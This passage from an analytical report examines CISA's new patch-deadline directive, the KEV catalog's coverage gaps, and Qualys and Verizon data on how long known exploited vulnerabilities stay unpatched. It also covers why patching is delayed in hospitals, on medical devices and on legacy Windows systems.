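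CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days and triage |
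| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

"Triage" is a forensic check for signs that an attacker has broken into the machine. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which may be years away.

Suppose an agency runs the same software on an exposed server and an internal one. On 14 December, CISA lists a flaw in the software that gives attackers total control but that they cannot exploit automatically. The agency must patch the exposed server by 17 December and check it for intruders. It has until 28 December to patch the internal server, and the directive does not require it to check that server. Without the listing, the agency would have had 14 days to patch the exposed server and could have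 left the internal one until its next upgrade.

A deadline can change when the answers change. If the agency took the exposed server off the internet on Tuesday, its deadline would lengthen to 14 days. Disconnecting a machine gives more time in six of the eight possible cases. It would not help here if attackers could automate the attack, because a listed, automatable flaw that gives total control has the three-day deadline on internal machines too.

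Several published summaries get these cases wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) applies a three-day deadline and triage to every listed flaw that gives total control, which is wrong for the internal server in the example. Automox makes the opposite mistake, giving a listed, automatable flaw with total control a longer deadline on an internal machine. Both companies sell tools for this work, so customers may well set deadlines from these descriptions. DePinto and Wang reproduce the directive's table in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, written for Datadog, another vendor. Their version matches CERT/CC's in all 16 cases.

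CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes the deadline as depending on how many of the four criteria a flaw meets. Automox calls this kind of description wrong, but it works for the shortest deadline, three days, which applies to every flaw that meets at least three criteria and to no others. It fails for the longer deadlines, which depend on which criteria a flaw meets. A flaw that meets only one gets 14 days if that criterion is KEV and 60 days if it is exposure or automation. If it is total control, the fix can wait until the next upgrade.

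Vulnerabilities that have a three-day deadline and require triage involve more work than installing a patch. CISA's guidance recommends that an agency decide within two hours of a listing whether triage applies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Staff should then save evidence before patching, including the contents of memory, which disappear when a machine loses power, and finish a written report within 72 hours.

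The catalog still gives one due date for each CVE, although the directive can set different deadlines for the same CVE on different machines. Of the six flaws that CISA listed on 26 August, two had due dates three days later and four had due dates 14 days later. An organisation that follows only the catalog's dates may therefore patch some exposed machines later than the directive requires.

### How well federal agencies met the deadlines

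CISA's public evidence on the 2021 deadlines consists mostly of totals. The Record reported that Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, told Congress in 2023 that the agency had directed the remediation of over 12 million instances of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in two years. That total can't show how often agencies met the deadlines without a count of the instances they fixed late or not at all. According to SecurityWeek, the directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines.

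Research by Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, suggests that federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than other organisations but still missed many. According to SC Media's summary, *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws*, 40% of organisations outside the directive met the deadlines, and federal agencies were 63% more likely to meet them. If the 63% compares rates, agencies met about 65% of their deadlines. If it compares odds, as statistical models often do, they met about 52%. Bitsight works largely from what it can observe over the internet, so the result is weak evidence about office PCs and internal servers.

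An audit also found the Department of Veterans Affairs deficient in vulnerability management in fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop. The finding is about vulnerability management in general and does not include how often the department met KEV deadlines.

There is no record of compliance with the new deadlines yet, because they don't become binding until 7 December. But CISA was already setting very short deadlines in individual cases. In October it gave agencies only days to fix flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the extent of successful attacks was unclear at the time. That fits CISA's practice of counting attempted attacks.

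CISA expects the new system to save work overall. CyberScoop reported that CISA analysed one large agency and found that 1% of vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section and now works at runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

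Beardsley's doubt remains despite CISA's 1% figure, because in an agency with two million vulnerability instances, 1% is still 20,000 urgent fixes. New listings are also frequent. 0dayNews counted 75 KEV due dates in the 60 days before early December, more than one a day. Tenable notes that most exploited flaws give attackers total control, so many listed flaws on exposed machines will need a forensic check as well. Even if only a small share of its flaws are urgent, an agency could have a three-day deadline running most of the time.

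### Exploited flaws that are missing from the catalog

Under the new directive, agencies get more time to fix an exploited flaw if it is missing from the catalog. If CISA had not listed the flaw in the earlier example, the agency would have had 14 days for the exposed server instead of three, even if attackers were already using the flaw. The Wiley Rein alert makes the related criticism that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them.

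Judging by CISA's figures, the gap could be large. When there were just over 160,000 CVEs, CISA stated that attackers had exploited less than 4% of them. Four percent would be about 6,400 flaws, roughly three and a half times as many as the catalog holds today. The real gap could be much smaller, because 4% is an upper limit and some exploited flaws may have had no clear remedy.

Other lists include at least some exploited flaws that are missing from CISA's, although the lists' sizes are hard to compare. In mid-2026 the list from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had 32 entries, and the one from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, had 17, according to GCVE's *KEV catalogs*. Both are too small to replace CISA's list, but they may include attacks in Europe that CISA has not recorded.

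The Shadowserver Foundation lists 1,307 flaws seen in attacks on its honeypots around the world. Honeypots mostly imitate services that attackers can reach from the internet, so they are likely to miss flaws that an intruder uses only after getting into a machine, such as the two Red Hat flaws from 2015.

A larger list called Previdian has 2,804 entries. It is almost certainly the same list as KEVIntel, which GCVE earlier showed with 2,514 entries under the same identifier and description. At least 990 of Previdian's entries are absent from CISA's catalog, which has only 1,814. Some of these may never have been exploited, because GCVE describes the list as using confidence scores, which suggests that it includes some flaws on weaker evidence than CISA would accept.

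VulnCheck keeps its own catalog, and Garrity writes that the company often has evidence of exploitation days, months or even years before CISA lists a flaw. This is plausible, given how late some CISA listings are, but VulnCheck sells the data, and Garrity does not report how often VulnCheck is earlier.

In 2025 Peter Mell of the US standards institute NIST and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed estimating the number of exploited flaws statistically. Their method, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, starts from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that estimates the chance of an attack on each CVE in the next 30 days. It combines a flaw's past scores into the probability that attackers have used it at least once. In its basic form, with scores p₁ to pₙ for successive 30-day periods, the calculation is:

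P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A flaw that scored 5% in each of 12 periods would have a probability of 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, of having been exploited at least once. Adding up these probabilities for all CVEs gives the expected number of exploited flaws. If that number were 10,000, a catalog of 1,814 flaws would cover about 18% of them.

The method depends on accurate EPSS scores, but these often rise late. Kjoelen found that EPSS had reached 10% before CISA's listing for only 19% of the flaws added since 2023. For another 57% it reached that level only after the listing, and for 23% it never did. Thousands of small probabilities can still add up to a realistic total, but low scores on individual flaws make it hard to tell which ones are missing from the catalog. EPSS also uses KEV listings as one of its inputs, so it is not an independent check on them.

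The formula also treats attacks in each period as independent of attacks in earlier ones. Suppose attackers use only the same 5% of a group of similar flaws every month. Each flaw might then score 5% throughout the year, and the formula would give each a 46% chance of having been used by the end of the year, although attackers had used only 5% of the group.

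## How long do known vulnerabilities stay open?

Four weeks after CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog, about a third of the instances that scanners find are still open, and about 9% are still open after a year. These figures, for the twelve months to October 2025, come from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), which follows about a billion instances at more than 10,000 organisations. Qualys sells scanning and patching tools, and the organisations are its customers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the American telecoms company's annual study of break-ins, includes Qualys' results beside figures that look far worse. In the latter, organisations completely fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws they had, and took a median of 43 days to do it. The two sets of figures mostly agree after allowing for what each one counts.

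### Averages and survival curves

IT departments often judge their patching by the average time to close a ticket, which is the record a scanning tool opens when it finds a flaw. This average leaves out tickets that are still open. Suppose a company finds a flaw on 100 machines, fixes 70 after 9 days and 20 after 60 days, and leaves 10 unfixed. The median over its closed tickets is 9 days and the mean is about 20, though a tenth of the machines are still vulnerable. If the company then fixes one of those ten on day 400, the mean rises to more than 24 days, even though fewer machines are now vulnerable.

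A survival curve starts with all 100 machines and shows the share still vulnerable on each later day. In this example, that share would be 30% on day 9, 10% on day 60 and 9% on day 400. Medical researchers use the same method to follow patients, many of whom are still alive when a study ends.

The data cover some flaws for only a short time. If a scanner finds a flaw in October and the data stop in December, the data don't show whether the flaw was still open on day 364. A standard survival calculation therefore drops that flaw after December instead of assuming it stayed open or was fixed.

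### Four years of known exploited flaws

Qualys's main measure of how long a flaw stays open starts on the day CISA lists it. Qualys groups the data into Verizon's reporting years, which run from November to October.

| Reporting year | Instances | Open at day 7 | Day 28 | Day 91 | Day 182 | Day 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 25.8% | 18.0% |
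| 2022–23 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 11.7% | 7.3% |
| 2023–24 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 2024–25 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 9.0% |

The best results came in 2023–24. A year later the curve had returned to roughly its 2022–23 level, and 35% of instances, or 184 million, were still open at day 28. Customers fix some instances before CISA lists the flaw (12.1% in the latest year and 16.6% the year before), so the curve starts below 100%.

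Qualys says that the first year coincided with the catalog's launch, when organisations were new to it, and that the data leave out findings customers marked as ignored or disabled. It does not claim that its customers represent every sector or region. A machine that installs an update before any scan detects the flaw leaves no record, so the curve omits the fastest machines. The 35% is therefore a share of the instances that a scanner found, and the share of all machines running the software would be lower. The data also stop in October 2025, well before Microsoft released almost 1,100 fixes in one day.

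Of the instances still open after a year, Qualys customers later closed 38% of those from 2021–22, 44% of those from 2022–23 and 29% of those from 2023–24. These percentages come from comparing how many instances were open at day 364 with how many were open when Qualys's data ended. They give reason to doubt Qualys's view that ordinary work will not clear the 9% still open after a year, and Verizon's expectation that nobody will address these 47 million instances soon. Customers had closed almost none from the latest year so far, but even that year's oldest flaws had been in the catalog for only about a year and a half when Qualys published.

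The latest curve is also nearly flat at its end, falling by only 0.7 points between day 280 and day 364. Qualys interprets this as a sign that work on these machines has stopped, but some of the flatness probably comes from the calculation. Qualys divides the number of instances open at each milestone by the total for the whole year. A flaw that CISA listed in September 2025 and that was still open when the data ended therefore seems to count as open at day 364, even though 364 days had not yet passed. Qualys warns that short observation makes the end of the curve look slightly too good. If the totals work as they appear to, it makes the end look too bad instead, and the true share open after a year is below 9%.

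The main part of the study has a second curve for 2025, which shows only 11.9% of instances still open at 90 days. The table, which comes from an appendix written for Verizon, shows 20.6% open at 91 days. Qualys says the two parts may differ slightly because one uses calendar years, but a gap of 8.7 percentage points is large. Qualys repeatedly describes the data in the main part as closed events, and removing the 8.9% of instances that never closed would lower the appendix's 20.6% to about 13%. The lower curve may well leave out unfixed instances, which a survival curve should include.

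### How 91% closed and 26% fixed can both be true

By the end of the data period, Qualys' customers had closed 91.1% of the instances from 2024–25. Verizon found that organisations had fully remediated 26% of their KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The figures differ mainly because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance, while Verizon counts a flaw once per organisation and calls it fully remediated only when every affected machine is fixed. A company that has patched a flaw on 399 of its 400 affected laptops has closed 99.75% of the instances, but Verizon would not count that flaw as fully remediated.

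Verizon's data covered 515,170 pairs, each matching one organisation with one flaw. Organisations had completely fixed the flaw in 26% of pairs, partly fixed it in 58%, and not started on it in 16%.

A short calculation shows how a small residue of open machines produces so low a figure. If each machine has a 91.1% chance of getting the fix, and the machines are independent of one another, the chance that all n machines get it is:

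P = 0.911ⁿ

With 14 affected machines, the chance of patching all of them would be 0.911¹⁴ ≈ 0.27, close to Verizon's 26%. It would be 91% with one affected machine and less than 1% with 50.

In practice, machines in the same organisation are not patched independently of each other. In Qualys' data, one well-known Windows flaw affected about 400 machines at the average organisation. If those machines were independent, the formula would give practically no chance of fixing them all, yet organisations do sometimes complete jobs of that size. So unfixed machines must be somewhat concentrated in certain organisations, and unsupported Windows PCs may be too.

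The figures in days differ for similar reasons. Among the instances that customers closed, the median time was 9 days from the first detection and 13 days from the KEV listing. Both medians exclude instances that are still open. The survival curve includes them, and half were closed roughly 17 or 18 days after listing, judging by the points for day 7 and day 28. Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer because it measures the time until the last machine in the organisation has the fix.

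| Figure | What it counts | Clock or date | Are unfixed cases included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | From first detection | No |
| 13 days (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | From KEV listing | No |
| 43 days (Verizon) | One flaw on all of an organisation's machines | From detection | No |
| 91.1% closed (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | When the data ended | Yes |
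| 26% fully fixed (Verizon) | One flaw on all of an organisation's machines | End of 2025 | Yes |

The 43-day figure covers only flaws that companies finished fixing, so it leaves out the 74% of cases they had not finished. Verizon appears to take the median completion time within each company and then the median of those medians. Because only about a quarter of cases were finished, the median time to finish for all cases must be longer than 43 days, but how much longer can't be worked out from the published data.

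Press and vendor accounts often drop these distinctions. IT Brew's *By the numbers* gives 43 days as the time IT staff took to patch a KEV flaw, and Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) calls it the median time to patch. A reader would conclude that a typical machine waits six weeks for a patch, but half of the instances in Qualys' data were closed in under three weeks. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* says organisations fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities "in CISA's catalog". No ordinary company has the whole catalog to fix, and the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 of the catalog's vulnerabilities in 2025.

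Verizon's two results are also less independent than they look. The 26% and the 43 days come from several scanning companies' pooled data on more than 13,000 organisations, while the survival curve comes from Qualys alone. Verizon does not list the companies in the pool, but Qualys is probably one of them, because Verizon thanks it as a research partner alongside Tenable, which says it contributed remediation data. If so, the worse results in 2025 on both measures partly reflect the same machines.

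### PCs, servers and network equipment

The totals combine office PCs with equipment that organisations patch far more slowly. Qualys compared types of machine using 52 KEV flaws for which it had a full record of the first attacks, though it concedes that these flaws may be better known than most. It reports that median closing times were consistently under 14 days on endpoints (PCs and other machines that people use directly), but often ran to months on infrastructure such as application servers, backup systems and network equipment.

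| Flaw | Where it occurs | Median days to close | Mean days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-26923 | Windows directory service | 13 | 55 |
| SpoolFool | Windows print service | 13 | 62 |
| Spring4Shell | A framework for Java programs | 49 | 266 |
| CVE-2022-1388 | F5 appliances that manage network traffic | 82 | 188 |
| CVE-2023-27532 | Veeam backup software | 116 | 196 |
| CVE-2023-21839 | WebLogic, Oracle's server for business programs | 125 | 242 |
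| Cisco IOS XE flaw | Routers and switches | 232 | 263 |
| ActiveMQ flaw | Software that passes messages between programs | 530 | 459 |

For the two Windows flaws, half of the closures came within 13 days, but the mean is more than four times as long because a minority of machines took many months. For the Cisco flaw, the mean is only 13% above the median, so closure was slow on most devices, not just a neglected few. After two months, an intruder would have to find one of the remaining machines with the Windows flaws, but could probably still exploit the Cisco flaw on most of the devices that originally had it.

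Qualys calls the gap between mean and median the "Manual Tax" and describes it as a consistent pattern, but in the ActiveMQ case the mean is lower than the median. Qualys also writes that, for the flaws that took longest to fix, even the fastest half of organisations needed seven to seventeen months. This is a mistake, because those figures are medians and the fastest half finished sooner.

Tenable sorted KEV flaws by type of product and found that in nearly all types, more than half of the affected machines were unremediated. Development tools had the highest rate, followed by virtualisation software and tools for managing computers remotely. This doesn't necessarily contradict Qualys, which counts 91.1% of instances as closed, because Tenable's comparison gives each type of product equal prominence, while a single flaw on endpoints can produce more than 12 million instances in Qualys' data.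 The 91.1% probably describes mainly PCs, and a specialised server product can be mostly unpatched without affecting it much. For the same reason, the totals would look worse in a year when CISA listed more server flaws, even if every IT department patched as fast as before.

Neither company gives a separate figure for Windows servers. Qualys groups systems into endpoints, infrastructure and edge devices (those that connect a network to the internet, such as firewalls), but doesn't say which group includes file servers or domain controllers. The directory-service flaw in the table suggests that Windows servers can get patches about as quickly as PCs, but it is one flaw, and scanners may have counted it on PCs too.

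### Exposure-days

Two organisations can have the same number of open flaws today even if one has left its flaws open for much longer. To capture this difference, Qualys multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the number of days each stayed vulnerable, and calls the result "Risk Mass". Four hundred machines fixed after one day give 400 exposure-days, and the same machines fixed after 100 days give 40,000. The total is the area under the survival curve when the curve plots the number of machines still vulnerable instead of the percentage.

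Its worked example is Follina, or CVE-2022-30190, a flaw in a Windows support tool that attackers could trigger with a specially made Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines, and attacks had begun 30 days before the flaw became public. Qualys divides the time into three periods:

- From the first attacks to disclosure, all 400 machines were vulnerable for 30 days, giving 12,000 exposure-days.
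- From disclosure to day 23, the number fell to about 170, giving some 6,200 exposure-days.
- After day 23, the number fell slowly to 90 on day 55, 65 on day 91 and 15 after a year, giving some 14,600 exposure-days.

The total is about 33,000 exposure-days. We can check the middle period against Qualys's percentages, which were 79% open on day 7, 57% on day 14 and 42% on day 23. Straight lines between these points give 2,506 exposure-days for the first week, 1,904 for the second and 1,782 for the next nine days, or 6,192 in all.

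Faster patching could not have removed the first 12,000, because there was no patch. Seventy percent of the exposure after disclosure came after day 23, when most machines already had the fix. A manager could therefore reduce the total more by finding the last 170 machines than by patching the first 230 a day or two sooner. An average closing time, which was 55 days for Follina, does not show how much of the exposure comes from the machines patched last.

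Follina also took longer to close than the 14 days that Qualys gives for endpoints. Microsoft released the patch about two weeks after the flaw became public, which accounts for much of the difference. Until then, administrators could only switch off part of the vulnerable tool, which Qualys may have counted as closure in the first week.

The measure is an imperfect estimate of danger because it counts every machine-day equally, although a public web server on the day after disclosure is in more danger than an unused laptop. It also adds up machines when an intruder may need only one. The 15 machines left after a year could be almost as useful to that intruder as the 400 on the first day, if the intruder can reach one of them. The 12,000 exposure-days before disclosure are the least certain part, because Qualys starts counting for every organisation from the first attack anywhere, and those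 early attacks had few targets.

### Whether a heavier workload caused the setback

Qualys' explanation for the worse results in 2024–25 is that organisations patched as fast as before but had too much to patch. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), by Qualys' head of threat research, reports that the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days while the number of KEV instances rose by 78% in a year. Verizon says that organisations did get worse at patching, but that the volume of work was the deciding factor.

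The 9-day median is weak support for the claim about speed because it covers only closed instances. It would stay the same if organisations kept fixing the easy machines in 9 days and gave up on more of the difficult ones. Qualys also reports that the mean fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days, but newer data would be expected to show a lower mean anyway. An instance from 2023–24 that took 600 days to fix can already be included in the older mean, while a similar one from 2024–25 is still open and therefore excluded from the newer mean.

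Growth in workload also doesn't predict the results in the earlier years. The number of instances rose by 145% between 2022–23 and 2023–24, far more than in the following year, yet results improved at every milestone. Perhaps organisations had spare capacity in 2023–24 and ran out of it a year later, but four annual figures are too few to rule out other explanations.

It is unclear how much of the growth was extra work. In the main part of its study, Qualys attributes the growth since 2022 to both "rising vulnerability volume and broader organizational coverage". In the appendix, it says that the number of organisations grew only modestly and that the growth therefore came mainly from more exposure within each one. Verizon agrees that the number of organisations hardly changed. But Qualys' appendix also partly attributes the low rate of early fixes in 2022–23 to a broader population of customers,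 and none of these accounts gives the number of machines. If a company had Qualys' tool on 2,000 PCs one year and on all 5,000 the next, its recorded vulnerability instances could more than double without any new work for the people who patch.

Verizon found that the median organisation had 11 KEV flaws to fix in 2024 and 16 in 2025, an increase of 45%. For instances to rise by 78%, each flaw would also have to appear on about 23% more machines, so more flaws and more machines per flaw probably both contributed. This split is only approximate, because the two figures come from different samples and one is a median while the other is a total.

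In Qualys' data, the share still open at day 7 rose by 8.1 points (from 60.0% to 68.1%) when measured from the KEV listing, but by only 1.9 points (from 58.3% to 60.2%) when measured from the first detection on each machine. Most of the first-week setback therefore arose either before scanners found the flaw or because customers had fixed fewer instances before the listing. This suggests a problem with coverage, or at least late detection.

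Adding machines to a scanner during the year would produce this pattern. Suppose CISA adds a flaw to KEV on 1 March and a company first scans a group of old PCs on 1 May. Measured from the KEV listing, the flaw has been open on those PCs for two months before anyone has a ticket to fix it, whereas the count from detection starts on 1 May. Slower scanning or slower development of detection tests would have a similar effect. Qualys publishes the figure measured from detection only for day 7, so readers can't check whether the later milestones follow the same pattern.

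Wider coverage could also help to explain the fall in full remediation from 38% to 26%. If each machine has a 91.1% chance of being patched, the earlier formula gives a 39% chance of patching all of 10 machines and a 27% chance of patching all of 14. An organisation that scanned 40% more machines would therefore look much worse on Verizon's measure, even if it patched each machine as reliably as before. Coverage may not have caused the fall, but the fall is poor evidence of slower patching unless the number of machines stayed constant.

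Qualys is probably right that patching in the first week after detection hardly slowed. Its stronger claim, that workload caused the setback, is plausible but unproven, and its explanation of where the workload came from is inconsistent. Qualys also has a commercial interest in this claim, because it sells automation, which is the remedy if people are already working as fast as they can.

Qualys and Verizon suggest that the first-week results show a limit on how fast organizations can patch. Seven days after detection, between 58% and 64% of instances were still open in each of the four years. Verizon says this might be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for patching. According to IT Brew, Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's study, said at its launch that patching faster was now impossible. In runZero (2026), Tod Beardsley concludes that at least half of the best security teams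 would find it nearly impossible to fix every KEV flaw within a week of detecting it.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. They combine all of Qualys' customers, so a figure of 40% closed in a week could include some companies that close 90% and others that close 10%. When Verizon says that organisations "at their very best" fix 30–40% in the first week, it means the best years, not the best organisations. The published figures don't separate security teams by quality or budget. The average would also have stayed steady over four years if most companies had kept the same patching schedule, whether or not they could have patched faster.

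### An earlier measurement of company machines

Companies were slow to patch their last vulnerable machines even before the KEV catalog existed. In *Mind Your Own Business*, Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues (2019) studied nearly three years of data from 28,000 enterprises with 82 million client machines and 73 million public-facing servers. For 12 common programs on client machines, patching 90% of the vulnerable machines took more than six months on average. Companies patched faster than home users, and patching was much worse for server programs than for client programs, as in Qualys' comparison.

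Qualys' customers closed 90% of instances at about the same pace. In 2023–24 they had closed 90.8% by day 182. In 2024–25 they had closed 86.6% by then and passed 90% only around day 280.

The comparison is loose. The older study covered all known flaws in its 12 programs, while Qualys covers all kinds of products, counts only flaws that attackers are known to have tried to exploit, and measures from the date of listing. We would expect organisations to fix the KEV flaws sooner, since the catalog exists to prioritise them. But those fixes still took six to nine months to reach 90%, which suggests that listing a flaw does little to speed up patching on the slowest tenth of machines. It may do more for the rest, but we can't tell that from the older study's 90% mark.

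## Why do patches arrive late and old systems stay in use?

Patches in an Australian hospital system often arrived late because people were waiting for one another, according to Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*. A state health agency had hired an American company to patch its 1,500 servers, and the two organisations met every two weeks and kept a log of patching tasks. The researchers analysed the log entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 of the meetings.

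The log held 268 tasks, of which 232 were closed. The researchers compared the closed tasks with the agency's time limits, which allowed two days to retrieve new patches, a week to assess the servers, a week to test and two weeks to install. After excluding tasks that were duplicates, irrelevant or incomplete, they found 132 late and 57 on time, so about 70% were late. The share of patches that were late could differ, because a task could be anything from one server's failed update to a new schedule, and staff probably logged mainly the jobs that needed discussion. Leaving out the 36 open tasks may also have hidden some of the longest delays.

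Most late tasks had several causes. The researchers found nine causes, which occurred 417 times in total, or about three per late task. Poor planning and execution accounted for the small share not shown here.

| Cause of delay | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination between teams, hospitals and vendors | 24.9% |
| Late information, such as scan reports or server details | 16.8% |
| Complex or faulty patches | 13.7% |
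| Work that tools could not do without an expert | 13.4% |
| Too few staff, too little time or weak infrastructure | 9.6% |
| Management approvals, change freezes and holidays | 7.4% |
| Limits on taking services offline | 6.0% |
| Shortcomings of the patching tools | 4.6% |

These shares show how often each cause occurred, not how long it delayed patching. Although 54% of the late tasks concerned installation, the longest average delays, 3.6 months, were in testing and in scanning and assessing the servers.

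### Downtime and the risk of breaking something

Installing a patch on a server usually means restarting it, which stops the service it provides. The health agency normally allowed four hours for this. Some updates needed several restarts and had to wait for a longer window, which the hospitals were reluctant to grant. One participant said staff always phoned the ambulance service before patching its system, even when they already had approval.

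Small scheduling problems could last for weeks. One server's patching window, from midnight to 3 a.m., clashed with its full backup. In May 2019 the team proposed moving the window to the morning, and five weeks later the team was still waiting for an answer. That November, a change freeze (a period when nobody may alter the systems) delayed the month's patches until early December. They took the place of December's patches, which presumably had to wait until January.

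Limits on taking services offline make up only 6% of the causes in the table, but this understates the effect of downtime, because many of the approvals, freezes and unanswered messages in the other categories were also about when a service could stop.

Testing takes time because a faulty update can stop a service. A participant from the agency said testing and approving new patches within a week was always a challenge. A participant from the contractor added that some systems had no test copy, so staff tested patches on the live systems, where failures caused further delays.

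Cumulative updates make it riskier to postpone a patch out of caution. Microsoft fixed 966 flaws across its products in September 2026, according to a count that Bissett cites. An administrator who postponed that month's Windows update because of one incompatible program went without all the new Windows fixes it contained.

### Unclear ownership and missing machines

Staff in the hospital study sometimes did not know whom to contact about an error, or which outside supplier was responsible for it. Delays between the two organisations' own teams were more common than delays caused by hospitals or software vendors.

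One task in the log was to replace an outdated version of Internet Explorer on servers running Windows Server 2008. The plan allowed a week, but the job took 11 months, from June 2018 to May 2019. Almost four months after it began, no one had yet confirmed that the agency had approved the contractor's quote, and the contractor had not yet supplied a list of the affected servers.

Responsibility for patching is even less clear when a hospital uses equipment it does not control. In Healthcare Brew's *Cybersecurity concerns plague medical devices, even in 2025* (2025), Jon Miller, who runs the security company Halcyon, gives the example of MRI scanners. Other companies typically own and operate the scanners, which run proprietary software, so patching is up to the manufacturer. The hospital's IT department may know about a flaw but be unable to fix it.

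IT teams can't patch machines they don't know about. The teams in the hospital study kept no shared online record of their servers and patch versions, and had to ask one another for the details. According to a University of Minnesota course on medical devices, ordinary inventory tools miss many such devices. Scanning companies can't count machines that their tools never reach, so it is hard to tell how much unknown machines add to patching delays. Those machines are probably in worse condition than the ones in Qualys' and Lansweeper's data.

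### Equipment that needs the manufacturer's approval

In *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020), ECRI, an American organisation that evaluates medical technology, advises hospitals to wait for specific guidance from the manufacturer before patching a medical device. The advice covers computers that look like ordinary PCs, such as radiology viewing consoles and laptops connected to ultrasound probes. According to the Minnesota course, a manufacturer can take months or years to validate an update.

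Replacing the whole operating system is even harder. Esben Dochy of Lansweeper told Computer Weekly that doing so on certified medical equipment can require new approval from regulators. In retail, compliance rules or warranties tie many devices to one version of Windows.

For *Patching Up* (2025), Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three device manufacturers, and collected data on how 25 devices received updates. Both groups found updates laborious and costly. The researchers doubt that conventional patching can work in healthcare without overwhelming it. Their sample is too small to show how common each obstacle is, but it suggests that hospitals could not solve the problem just by working harder.

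According to an FBI paper cited by Healthcare Brew, 53% of connected hospital devices had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022.

### How many machines cannot run Windows 11

Old hardware keeps only 2.8% of the remaining Windows 10 machines from moving to Windows 11. Libeer puts the share at 7.8% in consumer and retail businesses, 6.1% in transport and logistics, 3.0% in manufacturing and 1.1% in healthcare. The share is 3.8% in large enterprises, which Libeer says is because they upgraded the easy machines first. The 3.8% figure is hard to reconcile with 2.8% overall, since large enterprises seem to own most of the machines in the data, but both figures are small.

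Libeer concludes that healthcare's problem is delayed migration rather than hardware that cannot be upgraded. This goes too far, because the 1.1% figure covers only whether a computer meets Microsoft's hardware requirements, so it is a minimum for the share that cannot be upgraded. A PC attached to a scanner can meet all the requirements and still have to stay on Windows 10 until the scanner's manufacturer approves the change.

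Industrial operators give a very different picture. TXOne Networks' *The Legacy OT Dilemma Part 2* (2026) reports a survey of 550 senior decision-makers in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden and the UK. The most common barriers to replacing old systems were:

- compatibility with older equipment (54%)
- the cost of replacement (38%)
- the risk of downtime during an upgrade (35%)
- a lack of vendor support for newer systems (21%)

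The survey also found that 51% of the organisations had a security incident involving legacy Windows in the past year. Libeer's 43% figure comes from TXOne's 2025 survey.

The two sources are compatible because they measure different things. Lansweeper counted computers, mostly in offices, and checked their hardware. TXOne asked managers about factory systems, where the obstacle to upgrading is often the machinery that a computer controls. In its survey, 55% said protecting legacy systems costs less than upgrading them. TXOne sells such protection, so it benefits if customers believe replacing old systems is impractical.

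Most office PCs could probably move to Windows 11, but 11–12% of Windows machines at technology and telecoms companies still run Windows 10, even though these companies have little certified equipment. If ordinary delay is as common in healthcare, it would account for about half of the 23% of Windows machines in that sector that still run Windows 10. Certified equipment, tighter budgets and other causes would account for the rest.

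### The cost of upgrading and of paid fixes

Extended Security Updates (ESU) for Windows 10 cost a business $61 per machine in the first year, double that ($122) in the second, current year, and $427 over all three years. *When to use Windows 10 Extended Security Updates* (Leznek, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog for administrators, confirms the first-year price and the doubling, so Computer Weekly's first-year figure of $66 is wrong.

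Some customers pay much less. The first year cost $45 for each machine updated through Microsoft's cloud services, Intune or Autopatch. Microsoft says Windows 10 virtual machines in several of its cloud products get the fixes free. Schools and universities pay $1 per machine in the first year, and the price doubles each year as it does for other customers, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs*, so three years cost them $7.

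A company with 1,000 PCs would have 169 running Windows 10 if it matched the average in Lansweeper's data. The second year of Extended Security Updates (ESU) would cost it about $20,600 at list price, or about $30,900 if it skipped the first year, because it would have to pay for both. Upgrading to Windows 11 is free for PCs that meet its requirements. ESU therefore makes financial sense mainly for machines that cannot move yet, which may help explain why only about 14% of Windows 10 machines have it.

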